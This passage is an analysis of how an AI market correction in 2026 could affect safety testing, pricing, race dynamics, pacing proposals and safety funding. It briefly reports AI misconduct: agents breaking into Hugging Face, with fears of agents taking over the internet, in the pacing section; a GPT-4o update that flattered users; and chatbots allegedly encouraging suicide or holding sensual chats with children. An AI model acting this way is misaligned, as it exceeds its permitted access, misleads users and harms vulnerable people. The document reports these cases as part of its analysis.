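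Higher bills made customers look elsewhere. Some turned to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run. Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper models could do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek charged about 28 cents for output that cost $25 on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and its model performed nearly as well on complex coding (Axios, *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero*, 2026). Businesses had also begun using software that switches automatically between models to save money (OODA Loop, *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*).

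In June, OpenAI was considering large price cuts in case Anthropic made them first, while both companies were preparing to sell shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026). On 30 July it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest new model, by 80 per cent, three weeks after launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) describes what followed. In August OpenAI cut the price of Sol for three months, and Anthropic made a temporary discount on its Sonnet model permanent. On 22 September the two companies released cheaper models on the same day. Luna's output price was $6 in June, and its successor's was 50 cents.

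Open-weight rivals also affect how many sales a developer loses by running safety checks. A company that hosts a downloaded model can choose not to run misuse checks, and a user with enough hardware can remove the model's built-in refusals. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that cheap open models limit what the leading companies can charge unless those companies clearly stand out. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic must cover the cost of their checks while competing with sellers who may spend nothing on checks.

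The cap is not fixed, however. DeepSeek cut the price of its larger V4-Pro model by 75 per cent in May, and Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) quoted an unnamed insider as saying that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity. That is thin evidence, and B360's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026) noted that some Chinese AI companies were raising their fees by August.

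### Were there idle chips?

Chips were scarce for most of this price war. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster of chips in spring 2026 to trying to buy drugs. In September the cloud company Nebius announced its second price rise in three months (KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*). Between late August and late November, the price of renting one of Nvidia's main chips rose 48 per cent while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent, according to Parekh.

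Idle chips therefore cannot explain the summer price cuts. More efficient models explain part of them. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less compute than Opus 5, and OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) also credited efficiency. But the gains OpenAI listed are too small to explain all of Luna's price cut. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna* reports 20 per cent lower serving costs and at least 15 per cent better efficiency in generating tokens. If the two gains multiply, the cost per token falls by about 30 per cent, but Luna's price fell by 80 per cent.

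On those figures, the new price covers Luna's running cost only if the model originally cost no more than 29 cents to run for each dollar of sales. Either OpenAI had been earning a margin of at least 71 per cent on Luna and gave most of it up, or it now sells the model at a loss, though there may also have been gains it did not list. OpenAI most likely cut the price in response to a rival's. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost.

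A surplus of computing power began to appear only in November, after AI shares had fallen. SpaceX, which now runs Elon Musk's AI business and rents chips to other developers, cut its rates for small clusters by 20 to 35 per cent, according to Parekh. Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 older chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Brokers said a well-known AI start-up was reselling compute it could not use, although it earned tens of millions of dollars a month (Faisal 2026, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*).

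SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip rents, found that contract prices for two of Nvidia's best chips fell 10 per cent in November, in most cases the first monthly fall on record. It attributed the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand, according to the Chinese news service 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Musk replied that rents were still rising steeply for large clusters with fast connections, and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips. SpaceX gains if customers believe that chips are scarce, but Musk was also asking to rent chips for its own chatbot, which supports his account.

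The chip market in early December was thus only a limited test of the idle-chip mechanism. A glut of large clusters would put much more pressure on prices, because frontier developers use those clusters and have committed to pay for them years ahead.

No public evidence shows that the price cuts led OpenAI or Anthropic to weaken their safety checks. Woolf saw no loss in output quality, but a customer who can judge the quality of an answer may not know whether a misuse classifier is still running. Anthropic's accounts also provide little evidence, since its adjusted margin fell by only four points in the third quarter and its largest price cuts came in the last month of that quarter.

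Lower prices can also increase harm even if every check stays in place. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests to many AI models, reported that the average cost per token fell to 43.3 per cent of its April level by October while total spending rose. Its customers must therefore have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. If the share of use that is harmful and gets past the checks stays the same, harm more than doubles.

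### Less time for testing

The best-known evidence of rushed testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities. Some testers had less than a week for the then-unreleased o3. Testers had been given six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only after two months. People familiar with the matter blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

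When o3 came out, the non-profit evaluator METR supported part of this account, writing that it had tested the model in a relatively short time compared with an earlier one. Automation can make up for some of the lost weeks, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. It is less useful for finding unfamiliar dangers, which people often discover by trying something nobody thought to include in the test.

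OpenAI had rushed a release before, at a time when it had no shortage of willing investors. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and that the company had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began. The launch came the day before Google's annual developer conference.

Google also put a release ahead of its safety paperwork in March 2025, when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without the document that normally describes a model's safety tests. It published a short version about three weeks later. Google could easily have paid for more testers, but its rivals would have kept advancing while it delayed the release.

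In the same spring OpenAI revised its framework for catastrophic risks so that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Under a clause like this, one company's careless release can lead others to lower their standards, whatever their finances.

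The clearest evidence of why a company might rush a release is the "code red" that Sam Altman declared at OpenAI at the start of December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier to strong reviews. Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant. A company desperate for cash would hardly have put off advertising, so the immediate driver was Google's launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve it.

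The system cards that developers publish with new models usually list the tests and scores but not how many days testers had between the model's completion and its release. Outsiders can count the days between launches, but this is a poor substitute because developers work on several models at once. OpenAI and Anthropic made eight launches between 26 June and 29 September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol, which Woolf called a "dud" in performance.

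OpenAI made both Sol releases during its second pause in training. A developer in financial trouble might also stop training but keep releasing products, since it could present the halt as caution while rushing out the models it had already trained.

So far, rivals' launches explain the shortened tests better than cash shortages do. A cash shortage would probably add to the pressure to keep up with rivals, because investors are more likely to fund whoever leads. But it could also ease that pressure if customers stop caring which model is newest.

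### Advertising and companions

The need for money seems to have mattered most in the case of advertising. In 2024 Altman called it a "last resort". In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of adverts in ChatGPT, which began the next month with American adults on its free and cheapest plans. Most of its hundreds of millions of users pay nothing, so every conversation with them had cost it money. OpenAI said that advertisers would not influence the answers and that adverts would not appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health.

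OpenAI also expected to need money for years. It forecast almost $280 billion of negative free cash flow through 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechRadar's *The AI bubble could burst without killing ChatGPT*. That means it expected to spend that much more on operations and investments than it took in. OpenAI turned to advertising while investors were still funding it generously, so the likely motive was this forecast rather than an immediate shortage of cash.

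Advertising gives the developer a reason to hold users' attention, because each extra hour of use brings in more advertising money, whereas extra use by a flat-fee subscriber only adds to costs. Tests for weapons knowledge or hacking would not detect a model that had become slightly better at keeping lonely people talking.

Companion products, which people use for friendship or romance, create the same incentive. Musk's company xAI introduced flirtatious animated characters for paying users in July 2025. That August, Altman said OpenAI had put users' interests ahead of growth by, for example, refusing to add a "sexbot avatar". Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI missed that date. He said the change would treat adults like adults, but it would also have given people another reason to subscribe.

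Meta did something similar out of fear of losing users to rivals, even though it was making tens of billions of dollars in profit each year. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that an internal Meta document allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, urged staff to loosen the chatbots' restrictions because he did not want to miss out as he had with Snapchat and TikTok.

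A competitor's reliance on adverts can also create an opening for a more careful company. Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl in February 2026 that Claude would carry no adverts. It could afford that promise because it earned most of its revenue from businesses. The same promise would cost much more for a developer whose users mostly don't pay.

### Buyers who pay for reliability

AI companies can win customers without cutting prices. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that businesses care about the cost of a completed task, which is the cost of one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts the model is expected to need. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.05 an attempt and succeeds half the time, while a better one costs $0.50 and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The cheap model then costs $0.10 a task and the better one $0.53. But if an employee spends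 $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost per task rises to $10.10 for the cheap model and $5.79 for the better one.

A developer can therefore keep its prices up by being reliable where mistakes are expensive to find. At the start of August Axios called Anthropic the "clearest holdout" in the price war, betting that developers would pay extra for safety and precision. The bet paid off insofar as Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast that quarter, but the premium it charged over the cheapest sellers was already shrinking. On 1 September it cut the price of rereading stored text with Fable, its most capable public model, by 75 per cent. Such text makes up nearly all the tokens that coding agents use. Opus 5.5 followed at a lower price three weeks later.

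Customers who pay for reliability are paying mainly for product safety, though, so their money gives the developer little reason to protect strangers.

Visible failures cost companies money, sometimes immediately. In February 2023 Google rushed to answer ChatGPT with a chatbot called Bard, and an advert for it contained a factual error. Its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with almost anything. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in trials liked it. OpenAI then promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

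Those failures were obvious within days, but others take much longer to affect the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility. The suit came fifteen months after GPT-4o's launch, much longer than a developer with only a few months of cash left could operate without new funding.

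A developer short of money may also launch fewer models, since training a new one could cost billions of dollars. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, told Axios that at some point "the next model doesn't matter to you", which he called "diminishing model returns". If customers agree, a developer could serve an existing model for longer, giving its staff more time to learn how people misuse the model and to improve its safeguards.

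Recent prices make that difficult for a company acting alone. Between April and October they fell to 43.3 per cent of their starting level, or by about 13 per cent a month. A developer whose prices fell that fast would have to sell 15 per cent more tokens each month to keep its revenue level. In a podcast interview that Axios quoted, Altman said that heavy use would let OpenAI pay for training without being "a gigantically high-margin business". But a small saving on safety checks makes the largest difference to profit when margins are thin. If OpenAI's sales stayed flat, as they did in October and November, it would have to raise prices, find more advertising revenue or launch something that customers would pay more for.

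## Would a correction slow the race between developers?

If a correction slowed every developer at once, each would lose less by testing for longer. People who hope for this outcome assume that investors' money keeps AI development so fast.

### What the money buys

AI models improve partly because developers train them with more compute and researchers find ways to get more out of each chip. Both depend on investment, which pays for the chips and draws people into the field. After a correction, developers could afford only smaller training runs than they had planned, and some would drop out. If AI looked less profitable, developers would also gain less from being first.

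A rough calculation shows how large the slowdown might be. If the compute behind the leading models grows fourfold each year, and better methods triple what each unit of compute can do, effective compute (the product of the two) grows twelvefold a year. If developers' budgets stopped growing, compute would still rise a little, because a dollar buys a better chip each year. The table puts that gain at 35 per cent a year.

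| | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from better methods | Time to a tenfold rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 4× | 3× | 11 months |
| Budgets stop growing | 1.35× | 3× | 20 months |
| Budgets stop growing and research slows | 1.35× | 2× | 28 months |

With these round numbers, each generation of models would arrive nine to 17 months later than in a boom. If budgets fell by half before levelling off, the 20-month wait would grow to 26 months. This would slow development but come nowhere near halting it, because efficiency would keep improving. A long slump would probably reduce those efficiency gains, though, because they also depend on staff and compute for experiments.

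A loss of funding affects AI progress more directly than the dot-com crash affected the growth of the internet. Internet traffic kept growing through the crash because the cables were already in the ground and a new user needed only a connection. An AI developer has to buy much more compute, or find better methods, for every large improvement.

The slowdown would also start late. Data centres take years to plan and build, and Anthropic cannot cancel most of the computing contracts it has signed. In *Bubble Politics*, an essay written after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Anton Leicht concludes that a crash would not stop progress towards advanced AI. He expects developers' valuations to fall and their access to chips and talent to tighten somewhat. But he thinks investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of construction, and many researchers work from conviction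 rather than for pay.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the autumn of 2026 while AI shares were falling, which partly supports his argument. The argument is weaker for a company like OpenAI, because a buyer can honor a commitment to buy compute only as far as it can pay. If OpenAI defaulted, however, the supplier would still have the chips and would rent them to someone else. OpenAI would control less compute, but the industry would have as much as before.

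### Fewer rivals or smaller leads

Slower progress does not in itself make a developer careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what leads developers to take precautions, and much later work on AI races builds on it. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

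A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, the teams' abilities usually differ by more than a team can gain by skimping on safety.

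Suppose every team knows every team's ability, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can draw level only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win also gives it 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by cutting safety. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by overtaking it. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead shrank from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader would cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would double from 40 to 80 per cent.

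The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, which is the main theoretical reason to welcome a correction that drives some developers out. However, adding teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own ability and skill matters a great deal. Knowledge of rivals also raises the risk, because a leader that can see a close competitor has a definite reason to skimp on safety. The percentages are far too high to be forecasts, since the model assumes a single winner and a single decision about safety, but they show whether each change raises or lowers the risk.

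If a correction removed one of three well-informed teams, the chance of disaster would fall from 53 to 42 per cent. But if returns to scale also flattened, extra spending would produce smaller differences in ability. Under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.1, a developer with twice its rival's compute has about 7 per cent less reducible error. If the exponent fell to 0.05, the gap would be about 3 per cent. Smaller differences in ability correspond to a smaller *μ* in the model. A fall in *μ* from 2 to about 1.45 would cancel the whole benefit of losing a rival, and a fall to 1 would raise the chance of disaster to 67 per cent.

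Flatter returns might also reduce what a developer gains by skipping a month of tests. If skill and skimping on safety both became half as valuable, *μ* would not change, because it measures their value relative to each other.

A smaller prize would slow the race only if it narrowed the relative gap between winning and coming second. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion and coming second is worth $50 billion, so *e* is 0.5. If a slump cuts both figures by 60 per cent, *e* is still 0.5 and nobody becomes more careful. If the figures instead fall to $40 billion and $35 billion because customers hardly care who was first, *e* drops to 0.125 and developers become more careful. Cheap models that nearly match the best ones help narrow the gap in this way.

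When all teams know each other's abilities, the risk for a given number of teams depends only on *μ* divided by *e*. Falling returns could lower *μ* by bringing rivals level, and lower *e* by making it matter less who wins. Nobody has measured either for AI developers. The "code red" at OpenAI and the steady launches in summer 2026 suggest that developers still thought being ahead was worth a great deal.

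### Consolidation

A shrinking market can support fewer companies. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper mainly about AI and renewable energy, models two competing developers and finds that one ends up with a monopoly if the market's revenue potential becomes too small. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that each company races harder when it has more competitors.

Which companies leave the race matters as much as how many do. Google can pay for AI out of its other income, and Anthropic has plenty of cash, so OpenAI or a smaller developer would be more likely to fall behind. That could increase the leader's lead. In the example above, a lead of 0.5 would allow the leader to be completely safe. But Google already had more money than its rivals when it moved its responsibility team out of its AI laboratory, so a well-funded company may use its advantage for something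 other than safety.

The company that falls behind is a greater worry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people in pairs to play developers in a race. In each round, players could move one step by developing safely or one and a half by developing unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

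The experiment did not confirm what the researchers had predicted beforehand. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and a separate measure of their taste for risk did not predict their choices. The clearest patterns came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han added afterwards. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. Players who were behind also made more unsafe choices, but this result was only just statistically significant and disappeared when the analysis left out players' first moves.

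This kind of evidence is suggestive at best, because players risked only part of a small payment, whereas a company risks its future. The experiment also kept the prize constant, so it could not test whether a smaller one would make players more cautious. Still, the result fits what the single-developer model predicts for a company about to run out of cash, and OpenAI could be in both positions at once. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with leading language models as players and extended it to more than two companies. The language models chose more extreme strategies than people did, which makes them a poor substitute for human subjects in research on how executives behave.

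### Would the race slow down enough?

Gan's model can be used to compare a shortage of money with an agreement to slow down. It covers three developers during what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute between customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. A catastrophe at any developer would ruin all of them, and the first to finish has the best chance of the largest prize.

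In Gan's model, racing developers get through this period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months if a common rule set the research share that was best for the group. The gap has two causes. Each developer bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and each wants to win. Gan removed these causes in both possible orders and averaged the results. The contest to win accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk if racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and for 44 per cent if it carries a 25 per cent chance. This supports the view that a smaller prize would slow the race. However, Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that developers would race that fast, so the model assumes the speed of the race it explains.

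In the calibrated model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the pace of progress. Those equations also show what a correction would do if developers went on giving half of their compute to research:

| Compute available to developers | Length of the takeoff period |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 months |
| Doubles every year | 22 months |
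| Stops growing | 32 months |
| Halves at once and then stops growing | 45 months |
| Doubles every six months, under a common rule on research | 69 months |

Even a severe, permanent loss of compute would delay the end of the period much less than the common rule would. A developer short of cash might also move compute from research to paying customers, and so slow down further. But if compute kept doubling every six months, halving the share used for research would lengthen the period to only about 22 months.

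Extra time helps only if developers learn something useful in it. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, and half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, so halving the share of compute spent on safety slows learning by only about 15 per cent. If compute stopped growing and developers made that cut, they would still end the period with about 50 per cent more safety knowledge than in the boom, because they would have 14 more months to learn. This is the strongest quantitative support for the hopeful view, but it assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and that safety research depends on its share of compute, whatever the total. A company that also dismissed its safety researchers would learn much less.

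A correction also differs from a common rule because it affects developers unequally. In Gan's model, if one developer slows to the pace that would be best for all, the others slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. A correction that cut OpenAI's research but not Google's would be closer to that case than to a common rule.

### Cheap chips and a rebound

Chips do not vanish when their owners run out of money. Rents for some of Nvidia's best chips fell in November 2026, and a deeper slump would make compute cheaper for everyone who still had cash. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what the price of compute does to safety. Developers in their model buy compute and divide it between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*, according to two formulas:

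*p* = *B* *X*ₚ^*β*  and  *s* = *A* *X*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the compute spent on performance and safety, *A* and *B* measure how productive that compute is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly more compute improves safety and performance, respectively. *θ* measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance improves. The developer with the better-performing model is more likely to win, *s* sets the odds of avoiding a disaster, and a disaster harms everyone.

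For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive compute makes the race safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and cheap chips let every developer double both kinds of spending. If *θ* is 1.5, *s* falls by about 16 per cent, because the models become harder to control faster than safety research improves. If *θ* is 0.5, *s* rises by about 19 per cent. Cheap chips after a crash could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety research keeps up with the models' abilities. Anthropic has warned that its models' abilities may outpace its safety measures, and models are becoming harder to test before release. Both suggest that *θ* is high, but neither measures it.

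In this model, if the value of winning and the cost of a disaster both fell by 60 per cent while chip prices stayed the same, developers would behave as if compute cost two and a half times as much. A correction therefore makes compute cheaper in effect only if chip prices fall by a larger percentage than the value of winning.

Cheap compute would probably not reach all developers equally, since a company with cash can buy a bankrupt competitor's capacity. When Jensen and colleagues lowered the price for only one developer, a small discount often made the race more dangerous, because the favoured company pushed ahead and its rival cut corners on safety. A very large discount made the race safer, because the rival could no longer compete and the favoured company could spend freely on safety. They solved the model numerically for many cases but did not prove these results in general. The model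 also does not let developers enter or leave the race, as real ones do in a slump.

A rebound could also come from newcomers. Researchers who lose their jobs at one developer can join another or start a company, and cheap chip rentals would lower the cost of starting one. Among driverless taxi companies, new competitors appeared soon after others gave up. But AI chips become outdated much faster than the fibre left over from the telecoms bust, so a glut would help newcomers only briefly, and a start-up would still need somebody to pay for its next generation of chips. A rebound therefore seems likely if investors return within two or three years, and much less likely if they stay away longer.

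### China

If US developers slowed down, Chinese ones might catch up. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China would be better placed to endure a bust, because state investment and subsidies support its AI sector alongside private money. It expected models to plateau soon, and US companies to raise prices and turn to defence contracts, leaving poorer countries to rely on cheap Chinese models. Models did not plateau, and US developers cut their prices in 2026, but the point about state funding does not depend on either prediction.

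The US lead in compute gives it some protection if investment falls. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and Anthropic has described the democracies' lead in compute as substantial. If US compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, a tenfold lead would last a little over three years. If US compute halved and then stopped growing, the lead would last about two years and four months. The same essay estimates that the safety measures advocates are asking for would affect the race with China by only 1 or 2 per cent. Even a short freeze in US investment would therefore reduce the US lead more than the proposed safety rules would.

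However, slower US progress would also slow Chinese developers if they learn from leading US models and research. *America First* makes this argument, which it describes as speculative, about deliberate limits on US developers. It would apply equally to a shortage of money.

A narrower gap could make developers in both countries less careful, as in the race model. Governments may also want to win for military reasons, which a fall in share prices does not change. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, with one variable for the size of the winner's advantage, and argues that self-interest could still lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A correction would reduce only the commercial part of that advantage.

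### Developers who ask for a slower race

Some developers called for a slower race before money became tight. On 12 September 2026, more than three weeks before the Nasdaq's record, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to align them.

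By the rough calculation above, a correction would delay each generation of models by nine to 17 months, which is about as long as Amodei wanted. But he wanted developers to use the time for alignment research, with outsiders checking. After a correction, managers short of money would use it for whatever they considered most urgent.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and refused to slow down alone, a position Mowshowitz also found in its prospectus the next month.

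Gan's result about one developer slowing down supports Anthropic on this point, but not completely, because the other developers also slow somewhat. A company also gives up very little by taking this position, because if no developer will move first, each can recommend a slower race and keep training.

Rivals quickly agreed. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Sam Altman wrote in reply, according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), and he promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also responded favourably. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) presented their support as a sign that the call was gaining ground. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.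 In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would gain as much from speeding up as before.

The main outside criticism is that Amodei's plan suits his own company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf says the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He also doubts that evaluators inside a company can stay independent without government backing. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's own staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that the money to pay them the same would come from people who have invested in Anthropic.

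This criticism is strong about the evaluators but weaker about the motive. A freeze helps whichever company leads at the time, and Karpf thought Anthropic was winning in September, but its lead was already slipping. Similar suspicions had come up in June, when Amodei called for compulsory testing of powerful models and Axios predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

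In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace frontier development as a whole. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

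The AI Futures Project proposes that the government begin with a temporary, compulsory pause in improving the most capable models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. This would be a smaller sacrifice for a company short of cash, because serving customers brings in money now and research does not. The rule would also stop richer rivals from outspending that company on research. A correction might therefore make a slowdown more attractive to OpenAI and less attractive to Google, which would lose the advantage its money gives it. During a glut, however, moving compute from research to serving customers would push prices down further, and thin margins make companies more tempted to cut safety checks.

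Competition law is also an obstacle to agreements between companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines the risk that US regulators would treat joint safety work as illegally restricting output, dividing the market or exchanging sensitive information. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter developers from cooperating, and surveys legal exemptions that could protect them. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

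The legal problem would be worse in a slump. When chips are idle and prices are falling, competitors that agree to hold back new models look much like a cartel propping up its prices, whatever their reasons. *OPEC for Tokens?* suggests that informal limits on frontier releases may be one reason token prices fell more slowly in 2026. Its evidence is thin, and its estimate that prices fell by only about 6 per cent is hard to reconcile with that summer's price cuts. But a regulator who saw developers slow down together just as their margins shrank would have good reason to ask whether the slowdown was keeping prices up.

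## What would happen to outside funding and rules for AI safety?

Developers' own budgets pay for only part of the work on AI safety. Universities, charities and government institutes test models and study dangers that companies have no commercial reason to investigate. Courts, regulators and insurers can make developers take precautions when managers would rather save the money. If these institutions continued this work during a correction, cuts inside the companies would do less damage. But most of the private money for independent research comes from people who grew rich on technology shares, so it could shrink at the same time as the companies' budgets.

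### Who pays for independent research

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, lists eleven funders that together gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. The figures are partly guesses, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another. The table shows the seven funders that gave or planned to give at least $20 million in either year.

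| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna: Meta, Asana, Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
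| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, provides more than half of the 2026 total. It grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Moskovitz runs with his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors gave more than $200 million through Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. It gave around $1 billion across all causes that year, so the couple probably supplied about four-fifths.

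Their fortune comes from Facebook, now Meta, and from the software company Asana, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). They also invested early in Anthropic, and in 2025 moved that stake to a non-profit so they would not profit from it personally. Outsiders don't know how much Meta stock they still own. Bloomberg stopped counting that stock in May 2025 because company filings no longer confirmed that they held it, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, which is a weak source.

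A foundation can keep giving at the same rate after its assets fall, but not for as long. Suppose it has $10 billion, half of it in AI shares, and gives away $1 billion a year. If those shares lost 60 per cent of their value, it would have $7 billion left, enough for seven more years instead of ten, ignoring investment returns. A foundation that expects the most dangerous systems within a few years might accept that and keep giving $1 billion a year.

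Coefficient Giving's urgency also depends partly on how AI companies are doing. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI grantmaking says the organisation is spending faster partly because transformative AI now seems likely to arrive sooner, and cites "unprecedented revenue growth at frontier AI companies" as part of the evidence. If revenue stopped growing, the foundation might have less money and feel less need to hurry.

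Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy called mission hedging. They have more to give if AI advances quickly and the danger grows, and less if AI disappoints and the danger is smaller. The hedge works only while share prices follow progress in AI, and in autumn 2026 prices fell while models kept improving. Critics add that these donors have a personal reason not to want developers to stop.

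### Promises made in Anthropic shares

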